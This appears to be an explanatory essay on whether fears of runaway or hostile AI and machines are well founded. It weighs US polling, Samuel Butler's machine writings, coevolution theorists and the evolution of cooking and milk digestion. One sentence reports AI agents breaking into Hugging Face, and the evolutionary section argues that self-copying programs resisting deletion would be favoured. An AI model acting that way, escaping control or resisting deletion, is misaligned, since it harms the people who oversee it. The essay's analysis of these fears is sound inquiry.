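# Are fears of runaway or hostile technology well founded? The fears and the evolutionary views of humans and machines, tested case by case

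## What people fear, and what the evolutionary views claim

Many people fear that machines will slip out of human control or turn on the people who built them. This fear is older than the computer, but today it is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). Rival views hold that humans and their technology evolve together. Most writers who hold these views expect cooperation or mutual dependence, though some use the same reasoning to argue that machines will displace us. Both sides make claims about how machines behave, so real cases can be evidence for or against them.

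Here, runaway technology means a technical process that keeps growing or acting after the people responsible can no longer stop or steer it in time. If the damage takes an hour and the remedy takes a week, the process has run away, even if people eventually stop it. Hostile technology means machines that act against people's interests. Whether such machines also intend the harm is a separate and usually harder question.

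### Four claims in one fear

The popular fear combines four claims: machines escape control, they act against people, they mean harm, and the result is catastrophe. Readers and filmgoers have mostly met these claims together. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student makes a living creature and abandons it, and the creature murders the people closest to him. The novel already includes a fear of reproduction, since Frankenstein destroys the mate he had promised the creature because he fears their descendants would threaten humankind. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot"; its manufactured workers revolt and kill every human but one. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the expectation that a robot will turn on its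 maker the "Frankenstein complex". He thought it unreasonable and wrote his own robots as engineered products with built-in laws against harming people.

Outside fiction, some of the four claims are often true of a technology when others are false. LES-1, an experimental communications satellite that the United States launched in 1965, stopped transmitting in 1967, and in 2013 a radio amateur in Cornwall picked up its signal again. Nobody can command it or switch it off, but it does no harm.

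A diesel engine can escape control and do damage without any ill will. When a turbocharger seal fails, the engine can start burning its own lubricating oil. Turning the key cuts off the fuel, but the engine keeps racing until the oil runs out, something breaks or somebody blocks the air intake. It can wreck itself and injure a bystander.

Escape can also stop well short of catastrophe. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. Each copy checked whether the machine already held another one, but Morris had made it install itself anyway one time in seven, so that administrators could not block it by falsely reporting that a copy was already there. That rate was so high that copies piled up and severely slowed thousands of machines. Morris could not stop the program, but administrators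 removed it within days.

Technology can also do great harm without escaping human control. For example, a government could kill millions of people with weapons that obey every order.

### How common the fear is

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll reached 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, according to *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* from Al-Ahed News, a partisan site working from news agency copy.

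Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. (An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little human direction.) For about half the public, then, the bigger worry is people doing harm with AI that remains under their control. This is striking because the poll came only two months after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Quinnipiac made people choose, and people can hold both fears. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

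YouGov, which polls an opt-in online panel, is the better source for change over time. Since April 2023 it has asked Americans how concerned, if at all, they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Later readings come from YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), except the one for late 2024, which comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing site that summarised YouGov's survey.

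| Date of survey | US sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
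| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The smaller surveys have margins of error of three to four points, so the difference between 43% and 46% means little, but the dip around the end of 2024 looks real. Concern in spring 2026 was about where it had been three years earlier, although AI systems had become far more capable, so the answers don't depend mainly on the state of the technology. A flat total can also hide changes within groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in its latest survey, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

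Saying that you are "somewhat concerned" probably doesn't commit you to much. In its second survey of April 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were about nine possible causes of extinction. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). An alien invasion came last, but 25% were still at least somewhat concerned about it. Only 43% of the same respondents were concerned about human extinction from any cause. That is inconsistent with the 66% for nuclear weapons, since extinction by nuclear weapons is one way of going extinct. YouGov attributed the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general outcome it belongs to.

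However, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This makes it hard to dismiss the fear as ignorance of the machines. Age may explain part of the gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those aged 65 and over.

A question about likelihood gives a lower figure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the American magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Exactly 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI. That leaves only about 2% who did both, so most of the 6% must have listed AI for some other reason, perhaps jobs. Lakshya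 Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. The figures also fit a less charitable explanation, that many respondents who answer "likely" do not believe it firmly enough to act on it.

### Why the polls cannot be lined up

The fear may have grown between YouGov's 45% in April 2026 and Quinnipiac's 73% in September, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the polls asked about different things. Saying that something could potentially threaten human survival is a much weaker claim than saying it will end the human race, and a person can consistently worry about one and not the other. Quinnipiac's interviews also followed weeks of news about rogue AI agents.

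The type of question can matter even more. In June 2025, 43% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about AI ending humanity. About six weeks later, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% picked robots or AI, while 55% picked nuclear war. It is unlikely that most of the people who were worried in June had changed their minds by then. People can say they are concerned about any number of dangers, but the later poll let them pick only three.

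A commenter in a forum discussion titled *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that YouGov's question about how "concerned" people are is ambiguous. It could be asking how worried you are given how probable you think the outcome is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might then answer "not very", but might answer "very" if they are thinking of how terrible extinction would be.

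Scales that name levels of risk are also hard to interpret. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* combined these into 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. That is more than double The Argument's 27%, but someone who puts the risk at 5% could call it moderate without calling extinction likely. The Argument also polled registered voters rather than all adults.

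Small changes of wording, though, may make little difference. Between its two surveys in April 2023, YouGov moved the question about AI and extinction ahead of one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and let people first say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was 46% both times. Whether two polls can be compared therefore depends mainly on whether they measured the same attitude (concern, likelihood or priority).

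Some widely quoted figures measure general concern about AI or expected job losses, not fear of runaway or hostile machines. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found in June that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In the same analysis, 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. A person can give both answers and still think a robot revolt is only fiction.

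### The evolutionary views

In natural selection, an inherited trait spreads because its carriers leave more copies than others do. For example, when a parent treats a child's head lice with an insecticide lotion, most of the lice die, but a few carry a mutation that protects them, and these lay the next eggs. Resistance spreads this way without any planning by the lice, and after enough treatments in enough homes, the lotion stops working.

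Manufacturers then bring out another product, say one that smothers lice instead of poisoning them, and different lice survive. This is coevolution, in which two parties change and each alters the conditions under which the other changes. The two need not change in the same way. Lice change by natural selection, while chemists redesign the lotions.

Coevolution also does not imply cooperation. Bees and flowering plants have coevolved and both benefit, a relationship biologists call mutualism, but lice have also coevolved with the lotions used to kill them. Anyone who concludes that humans and machines will cooperate because they evolve together therefore needs a further argument.

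There are four main ways of applying such ideas to machines:

- Tools are extensions of the body, so what evolves is the person together with the spade or the telephone, and the tool has no interests of its own.
- AI is a domesticated species, because humans decide which programs get copied, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies.
- Humans and AI are merging into one unit, in which neither could eventually reproduce or survive without the other.
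- AI is an evolving competitor, which could spread at human expense once programs copy themselves with inherited variation.

By 1872 the English writer Samuel Butler had argued both that machines are extensions of people and that they are competitors to them, so the disagreement is not simply one between biologists and pessimists.

Much depends on who controls how programs are copied. As long as people choose which programs survive, programs that please people should do well, although a program can please people without serving them. If programs copy themselves, natural selection favours whatever copies best, and a program that avoids deletion has an obvious advantage. The competitor view therefore supports a revised version of the fear. Such a program could escape control and act against people without the hatred that drives the story in *Frankenstein*, just as lice can resist treatment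 without malice.

Of the four views, the extension view is the most comforting about technology escaping human control. It offers no comfort to the 52% in a Quinnipiac University poll who worry more about what people will do with AI, because a tool can extend a murderer's body as well as anyone else's.

### What would make the fear well founded

A majority can be wrong about a technical matter, and Talking Points Memo warns against relying on majority opinion to judge what is true in this one. A fear of runaway or hostile technology is well founded if it meets four conditions, and each of the four claims must meet them on its own evidence.

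A well-founded fear needs a working mechanism, meaning a chain of steps that can each happen. "The computer becomes intelligent and turns against us" leaves out the steps. "Copies that resist deletion leave more copies" describes a mechanism, but someone still has to show that real programs vary and reproduce in the way it requires.

A well-founded fear also needs observed instances, but these can be smaller events produced by the same mechanism. Nobody would be left to observe an extinction, and people reasonably fear a full nuclear war without having seen one. Laboratory demonstrations count, but less than events in ordinary use, because the experimenter may have created the conditions that produced them.

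A runaway technology has to reach a scale that exceeds the available means of stopping it. Morris's program had a mechanism for spreading and did get loose, but administrators were able to stop it by disconnecting their machines and sharing a fix. Whether a countermeasure is adequate depends as much on the date as on the program. One that took days was adequate in 1988, when few people's lives depended on the internet.

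Last, the fear has to identify the cause correctly, because the remedy depends on it. Turning off the key won't stop a runaway diesel engine that is burning its own oil. A driver who thinks the engine is still getting fuel from the tank will keep turning the key instead of blocking the air intake.

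## Samuel Butler, 1863 to 1872: both views in one author

Samuel Butler emigrated from England to New Zealand, where he farmed sheep. Soon after he arrived, he got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue about Darwin's theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century. Over the next ten years he applied the theory to machines several times, taking two positions that writers still defend.

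### Machines as successors

Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. He compared the simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world, and asked where such rapid change was heading. He concluded that people were building their own successors. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Machines are developing much faster than animals and plants.
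2. Usefulness to people decides which machines survive, much as natural selection decides it for living things.
3. Engineers keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this power will do for machines what intellect has done for humans.
4. Nothing will halt the process.
5. Machines will therefore end up ruling the world and the people in it.

Butler was right about the speed, but he gave no reason to think the process would continue unchecked. He simply declared that no "truly philosophic mind" could doubt the outcome.

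The bigger difficulty is that selection by usefulness counts against his conclusion. If people keep only the machines that serve them, a machine that began to dominate its owners should go out of production. To take over, machines would have to keep multiplying after people stopped wanting them, which no machine could do in 1863. Butler acknowledged this, writing that machines depended entirely on people "for even the continuance of their species" until they developed reproductive organs of their own. Machines already helped to make other machines, but a person had to decide to build each one. His most important premise, that machines could come to multiply without people wanting them, was therefore untested.

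His machines are not malicious. They have no jealousy, greed or ambition, and they overtake humanity simply by being better. Of the four claims in the popular fear, Butler therefore gave up the one about machines meaning harm, more than half a century before *R.U.R.*

Butler expected the machines to treat us well. He argued that we are kind to our horses, dogs and sheep, and that we depend on them. Machines would depend on us to feed them, repair them and build new ones, so he thought it reasonable to expect the same kindness. But dependence only gives the stronger side a reason to keep the weaker side alive and working. An egg farmer depends completely on hens and may still keep them in cages. Butler's own example is also weak, since he claimed that our eating meat had made animals happier on balance.

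The dependence might also end. Butler thought people would help end it, because a machine that could reproduce would be so useful to them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, tested his remark about kindness with a mathematical model and found that dependence favours kindness only under certain conditions.

The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. This doesn't follow from the rest of the letter, because Butler had just said that people would probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals than they are now. He needed a further premise, that being ruled is bad even when it is comfortable. Many people would accept that, but he didn't argue for it. He added that if destroying the machines proved impossible, this would show that they had already enslaved us. It would show only that we need them, as a city needs its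 sewers without being ruled by them.

### Machines as limbs

On 1 July 1865 a London paper, the Reasoner, published a longer version of the same argument, according to Butler's 1901 preface to *Erewhon*. Four weeks later The Press printed his article *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), which calls the argument a mistake. The short gap makes it unlikely that Butler had simply changed his mind, and he seems to have been trying out both positions at once.

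The article begins with an ape that picks up a stick, leans on it, hits its younger brothers with it and eventually discovers that it works as a lever. Butler claimed that carrying sticks for millions of years taught our ancestors to walk upright. He had no evidence, but his main argument doesn't depend on this claim. A creature uses its limbs to act on the world, and it uses tools in the same way. People also inherit tools from their parents' generation and modify them, so tools have a line of descent as limbs do. Butler concluded that each invention is an extra limb and that when machines develop, it is really human beings who are developing. In his view, an umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a notebook holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

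The premise about command is the weak one. A passenger can't steer the train, and the railway company can refuse to carry him, whereas nobody can refuse him the use of his own foot. A runaway diesel engine is no longer under anyone's control. Calling machines limbs doesn't answer the fear that they will escape control, because it assumes the control that is in dispute.

No observation available in 1865 could have settled which of Butler's descriptions was right, because a steam engine works the same way whether we call it an animal or a limb. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only about machines that nobody wants any more. Once people stopped making them, such machines would disappear if they were limbs but carry on if they were successors.

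Butler also noticed that some people have far more of these limbs than others. Only a rich man in Christchurch could sail to England whenever he liked, so Butler claimed that rich and poor differ more in their physical organisation than the races of mankind do. He was partly making fun of snobbery. But if machines are limbs, a mill owner with a thousand horsepower can ruin a village of hand weavers using machines that work exactly as he intends.

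Butler used the same measure to rank whole peoples, and he got this badly wrong. He wrote that Chinese civilisation had become as fixed as that of ants because the Chinese had failed to invent new limbs. In the same article he credited the printing press with helping to make his readers what they were, although China had printers centuries before Europe did.

### A country that destroyed its machines

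In Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has given up advanced machinery because of a scholar's treatise. The narrator translates part of the treatise in *The Book of the Machines*, the first of three chapters on the subject. The scholar first argues that machines could become conscious. Anyone who had seen the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have wrongly said that nothing conscious could ever come from it. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window as if it knew what it wanted. If this behaviour involves some consciousness, the more advanced machines may have a little too. If it involves none, humans descend from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from existing machines in the same way.

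This is a good argument that we can't rule out conscious machines in advance, but the scholar goes much further and says that people should destroy the most advanced machines while they still can. He accepts that these are harmless and says he fears only the speed at which machines are changing. To justify the loss, he has to show that the danger is likely enough. But he only extrapolates that if machines have come so far in a thousand years, they may become almost anything in twenty million.

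Butler does try to answer an objection that his 1863 letter left open, that machines can't reproduce. He points out that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees to carry its pollen, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. People may be to machines what bees are to clover. This answers the objection, but it doesn't make machines our successors, since clover has depended on bumblebees for a very long time without taking anything over from them.

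His best argument is about competition. A manufacturer who refuses a better machine loses business to one who buys it, so each must keep improving the machines whether or not they like the result. The machines need no ambition or consciousness for this to happen. Selection by usefulness could also turn out badly this way, because a machine that is useful to each buyer can harm the buyers as a group.

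The scholar also correctly predicted that machines would one day hear each other directly. In Butler's time, one locomotive could warn another with its whistle only because a driver heard it. Airliners now carry equipment that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The equipment exchanges these signals without people, but it still has no aims of its own.

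A second Erewhonian scholar replies that machines are limbs, but fails to persuade the Erewhonians. Butler based this passage on his 1865 article. The Erewhonians scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cut-off they settle on after a long dispute over whether washerwomen may keep a certain mangle. The destruction provokes a civil war, which is said to have halved the population before the opponents of machines won. Butler had suggested in the letter that people might already be unable to destroy their machines, but in the novel they succeed, and the machines don't resist.

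Some reviewers took this as mockery of Darwin, and Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to deny it. He called the theory that machines would supplant us "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun", to show how plausible an absurd idea can sound. His real target, he said, was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. He may have exaggerated how little he meant the theory because he wanted to reassure Darwin, but he told readers much the same in the second edition. He took the view of machines as limbs more seriously. In 1901 he wrote that it had led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, a theory he still believed.

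A joke can contain a good argument, so Butler's letter doesn't refute the scholar, but it does help to identify the scholar's mistake. Machines resemble organisms in having ancestors and changing by small steps, but it doesn't follow that, like organisms, they can live without us.

### From limbs to coevolution

Edward Ashford Lee, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, combines Butler's two views. In his essay *Are We Losing Control?*, he recalls that for most of his 40 years as an engineer he believed he created his software. He now thinks that programmers mainly recombine code, languages and tools that others have left them, and that users decide what lasts. He illustrates this with an example from the French philosopher Alain. Boatbuilders in Brittany copied existing boats, and the badly made ones sank before anyone could copy them, so in a sense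 the sea shaped the boats.

Programs also change the people who use them. Lee argues that Facebook changes its users, who in turn change Facebook. He calls such systems "living", but explains in *The Coevolution* (Lee, 2020) that he means only that they have some autonomy and can sustain their own processes, not that they have rights or agency.

Lee concludes that we can't lose control of technology because we never had it. He thinks we can only nudge it, and that outlawing particular developments won't work. This goes too far, because country after country banned leaded petrol for cars, and by 2021 none still sold it. No single person controlled the change, but it was deliberate and it worked. In *Homo ex machina*, a mostly favourable review of two of Lee's chapters, the sociologist Tanja Kubes (2024) complains that he doesn't say how people could reduce the dangers he describes. This is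 a serious omission, because anyone who tells us to nudge technology should explain in which direction and how hard.

Describing technology as evolving does not show that it evolves in our favour. Sailors want boats that stay afloat, and those are also the boats that survive at sea. But products survive in a market if they sell, even if they harm the people who buy them. Cigarettes have changed for well over a century as manufacturers copied whatever sold and smokers formed habits around the result. This is coevolution by Lee's standard, yet smoking kills up to half of those who never quit.

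Lee recognises this, writing that the technologies that succeed are the ones that spread effectively, not necessarily the ones that do good. He bases his optimism on codependence instead. In a 2017 essay on the website of his book *Plato and the Nerd*, he notes that we rely on computerised banking while computers rely on us, and argues that if we encourage this codependence, symbiosis is more likely than annihilation. His argument is close to Butler's about kindness and has the same weakness, since it holds only while each side needs the other.

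### Three more defenders

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, goes further than Lee. In *What Technology Wants* (2010) he treats all technology, together with the laws and institutions around it, as one system, which he calls the "technium". He argues that it now develops itself, because each invention creates needs and openings for others. By "wants" he means tendencies, such as a tendency towards more complexity and more choice, and he doesn't think the technium has conscious desires.

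His main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone with the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. We would still have telephones if Bell had never lived, but this shows only that the inventor was replaceable. Bell and Gray knew the same telegraph technology and were after the same customers, which is enough to explain the coincidence without a system that develops itself. Simultaneous invention also doesn't show that a society must keep using what its inventors produce. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound for more than 25 years, then stopped in 2003.

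*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, applies the limb idea to the mind. It describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should count the notebook as part of Otto's mind, because we would call what it does remembering if it happened inside his head. Their conditions are that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. Butler had said in 1865 that a man's memory goes in his pocket-book, but he didn't work out such conditions.

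The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a thing can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. Spectacles help a person see without seeing anything themselves. Even if Clark is right, his conditions don't cover who else can change the contents. Otto trusts his notebook completely, so anyone who altered the address could send him to the wrong street. A phone that its maker updates overnight is easier to alter than a notebook.

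The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler argues in the first volume of *Technics and Time* (1994) that humans and their techniques came into being together, and that humans were not already complete when they picked up tools. A flint blade preserves something of how its maker worked, and a child who learns to use it receives experience that came neither from her genes nor from her own life. Tools therefore carry memory outside the body, and people become who they are by adopting it. Butler made a similar point when he called his readers children of the plough, the spade and the ship.

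If Stiegler is right, there was never a purely human nature for machines to corrupt, which weakens one romantic version of the fear. But his thesis applies equally to every technique. Vaccination and nerve gas are both part of the history that formed us, so we can't use it to decide which changes to welcome. How far tools have changed human bodies is a biological question that archaeologists and geneticists can partly answer.

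### Losing control without a rebellion

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, accepts that people and technology shape each other and finds this alarming. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he describes what he calls "reverse adaptation". Mars Hill Audio, which reprinted part of the book, explains the term as people adjusting their ends to match the technical means they have. They come to want whatever their tools can deliver, rather than looking for a tool to get something they already want.

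Suppose a school buys a machine that marks multiple-choice tests, because marking essays takes too long. Teachers start preparing pupils for questions the machine can mark. A few years later, the school says its purpose is to raise test scores, and nobody sets essays any more. The machine has done only what the school asked, and the staff no longer want to unplug it, although any of them could.

Winner thinks that asking who governs misses this kind of case. He thinks the better question is "What governs?" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*), meaning which technical requirements would shape a society no matter who held power. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann reads Winner's "autonomous technology" as technology that constrains human autonomy, so a machine doesn't have to act on its own to count.

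This is an objection to the limb view, because a limb is supposed to serve its owner's aims, and here the aims have changed to suit the limb. It is also an objection to the popular fear, since people watching for a revolt will miss this change. The school's machine isn't strictly a runaway technology, because the people responsible could still stop it, but they no longer want to. Butler's Erewhonians could get rid of their machines only because enough of them still wanted to.

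Winner's argument needs a limit, however. People who learn to read start to want books, and nobody calls that a loss of control. Adapted aims are a problem when people would reject them if they saw how they had come to hold them, and people can find that hard to judge in their own case. Winner suggests disconnecting a technology for a while to find out how it has affected us, which he calls epistemological Luddism. The school could put its marking machine away for a year. If the teachers were relieved to go back to essays, they would have learned that using the machine had changed their aims. If they no longer saw any point in essays, they would still have to work out whether they had changed their minds for good reasons.

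## Cooking and milk: how technology has changed human bodies

Biologists have evidence that cooking and dairying changed human bodies, whereas Butler had none that carrying sticks taught our ancestors to walk upright. People developed each technique, and it then affected who left the most descendants, so both are cases of coevolution. Both began long ago, so we can see how they turned out.

### Cooking

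Richard Wrangham, a biological anthropologist at Harvard, argues that cooking allowed humans to evolve large brains. Harvard Magazine's *How cooking made us human* outlines his reasoning. Heat breaks down the cells of a root or a piece of meat, so the body gets more calories from the food and uses fewer to digest it. An ancestor who ate cooked food could therefore manage with a smaller gut, a weaker jaw and smaller teeth. Guts and brains both use a lot of energy, so individuals born with slightly smaller guts had energy to spare, and natural selection could favour slightly larger brains. Eventually humans came to depend on cooking, because their smaller guts could no longer get enough out of raw food. Wrangham argues in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic* that our species can't survive on a diet of raw wild foods.

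The fossils show a change that fits this account. In *Energetic significance of food processing*, Carmody, Weintraub and colleagues date an increase in body size and relative brain size to about 1.9 million years ago. Rachel Carmody, a former student of Wrangham's, explains in the American Museum of Natural History's *Fire and the Brain* that these early humans had digestive systems too small for them simply to have eaten more of the same food. Each mouthful must have given them more energy. But they could have got that extra energy without fire, by eating more meat or pounding their food with stones.

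Carmody and Wrangham tested the first step of the argument on mice. Researchers already knew that cooking releases energy from starchy food, but Carmody, Weintraub and Wrangham pointed out in *Energetic consequences of thermal and nonthermal food processing* (2011) that nobody had tested meat. In a later experiment, described in *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet*, 24 mice lived for five days on beef or sweet potato, raw or cooked. Mice with unlimited cooked food ate fewer calories than mice on raw food but kept their weight, while the mice on raw food lost weight.

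Other researchers dispute the result for meat. In an experiment reported in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, mice ate similar amounts of raw or cooked meat for four days, and the weight of both groups changed similarly. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* points out that meat loses fat when it roasts over an open fire, a loss the mouse experiments excluded. A mouse eating cooked beef from a dish may therefore have done better than an early human eating a roasted antelope leg. The researchers agree that cooking helps with roots and seeds.

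The dates are a bigger problem for Wrangham. If cooking caused the change 1.9 million years ago, people must have been using fire regularly by then, but he accepts that archaeologists have found few traces of fire from before about 400,000 years ago. The oldest possible traces include those at two open-air sites in Kenya, both about 1.5 million years old. One site has lumps of baked clay among stone tools, but *The discovery of fire by humans* says a natural fire is hard to rule out there.

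Wrangham replies that early humans had jaws too weak and teeth too small for any plausible raw diet. He adds that human anatomy changed too little in later periods for cooking to have begun then. This argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the case against the alternatives. Carmody and Wrangham (2009) acknowledged that they needed more experiments to separate the effects of cooking from those of eating meat and pounding food.

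Two recent finds have narrowed the gap. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of sediment in a South African cave, formed between 1.79 and 1.07 million years ago. It contains the bones of small mammals that barn owls had eaten and coughed up. The researchers tested 32 white and grey bones with two independent methods, and both showed that all 32 were burnt. The bones lay about 30 metres inside the cave, too deep for a wildfire to reach, so somebody probably carried fire in and set light to the owl pellets on the floor.

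Michael Chazan, a member of the team, is comfortable with a date between 1.7 and 1.8 million years ago, according to Archaeology Magazine's *Traces of Homo erectus Fire Use Dated to 1.8 Million Years Ago*. That is close to the date Wrangham needs. But archaeologists have found no evidence of cooking in the cave, and Chazan thinks its occupants collected fire from the landscape and used it only occasionally. Occasional cooking would not have favoured smaller guts, because anyone with a smaller gut would have gone hungry between fires.

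The other find is from Barnham in Suffolk, England. PBS's *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study finds* (2025) describes a patch of baked clay, flint handaxes cracked by intense heat, and two fragments of iron pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck against flint. The site is about 400,000 years old, while the oldest previously known evidence of fire-making was about 50,000 years old. According to Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*, a group of Neanderthals lit fires there on several occasions. People who can light a fire can cook without waiting for lightning. But the Barnham fires came far too late to explain the first growth of the brain. According to *Burn Selection* (Cuddihy, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1.8 million years ago early *Homo erectus* already had a brain nearly twice the size of a chimpanzee's.

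Cooking has probably changed our bodies, since we now depend on it, but nobody has shown that it began early enough to have started the growth of the human brain.

### Who paid for the fire

Cuddihy and colleagues focus mainly on the harm fire has done. In 2004, nearly 11 million burns worldwide needed medical attention, and more than 180,000 people died of them. For most of the time humans have used fire, they had no antibiotics to treat infected burns. Cuddihy and colleagues propose that natural selection therefore favoured people whose bodies coped better with burns.

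They looked for signs of this in 94 genes whose activity changes in the burnt skin of both humans and rats. At least nine of the genes, and possibly 19, show a pattern in the human lineage that suggests natural selection favoured changes in the proteins they encode. Earlier studies found this pattern in about 2% to 5% of genes, which would be two to five out of 94. The excess is interesting but doesn't show that burns were the cause. Several of the 19 genes help fight infections, and disease could have favoured the same changes in people who never burnt themselves.

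Even if the genetic evidence turns out to be weak, fire clearly gave people warmth, light and protection from predators, and also killed some of them. A child who died after falling into a hearth left no descendants to share in the later gains. If natural selection did make human skin heal better, that was because people who healed badly died younger or had fewer children. Coevolution with a technology can therefore benefit a population and still harm many of its members, so anyone who promises that humans will benefit from evolving together with machines should say which humans they mean.

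### Milk

Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, using an enzyme called lactase. Most people make much less lactase after early childhood. Some keep making it all their lives, a trait called lactase persistence, which in Europe is mainly due to a single genetic variant. Researchers can date both dairying and the variant, because dairying leaves fat in pots and the variant can survive in old bones.

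Richard Evershed and colleagues did this in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Nature, 2022). Unglazed pottery soaks up fat from food, and the carbon in milk fat differs measurably from the carbon in body fat. The team gathered 6,899 animal fat residues from 554 sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500. For the gene, they used published DNA from 1,786 prehistoric people in Europe and Asia.

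The pots show that milk use arrived with the first farmers in most of Europe, though Greece is a puzzling exception. In north-western Anatolia, people were already using milk before 6000 BC. The earliest known carrier of the variant lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant became reasonably common only around 2000 BC. Europeans and their neighbours therefore used milk for thousands of years before many adults could digest it fully. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* puts lactase persistence in medieval Germany at 72%, about the same as today.

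Evershed and colleagues found that the amount of milk people used predicted the spread of the genetic variant for digesting it no better than assuming the variant gave the same advantage everywhere and at all times. This counts against the usual explanation, which is that people who could digest milk were better nourished, so the variant spread, people relied more on milk, and the variant spread faster still. If that were right, the variant should have spread fastest where people used the most milk.

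Adults without the variant also tolerate milk surprisingly well today. In the UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 people, about 92% of those without the variant mainly drank cow's milk, versus 93% of those with it. The variant made no meaningful difference to how long people lived or how many children they had.

Evershed and colleagues therefore propose that milk was dangerous only during famine or infection. Undigested lactose can cause diarrhoea, which a healthy adult survives easily. But when the harvest fails, people use up their other food and drink more fresh milk, and diarrhoea can kill someone who is already starving. An infection that drains the body of fluid could also make the diarrhoea deadly at any time. According to the University of Exeter (2022), people without the variant would as a result have been more likely to die before or during their reproductive years.

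To test this, the team used more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates to estimate population swings, as a sign of famine, and settlement density, as a sign of disease. The genetic data were 689 times more probable if population swings drove the spread than if the advantage had been constant, and 284 times more probable if settlement density did. These numbers are less decisive than they look, because they compare each explanation with just one alternative, a constant advantage, and because a dip in radiocarbon dates is only indirect evidence that people starved.

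Sunlight also predicted the variant's spread better than a constant advantage did. This fits an older idea, that milk helped people in the north, where weak sunlight leaves them short of the vitamin D they need to absorb calcium. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* supports this idea with signs of selection on genes related to vitamin D. The long delay is well established, but it is less certain why the variant finally spread.

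### How a small advantage spreads

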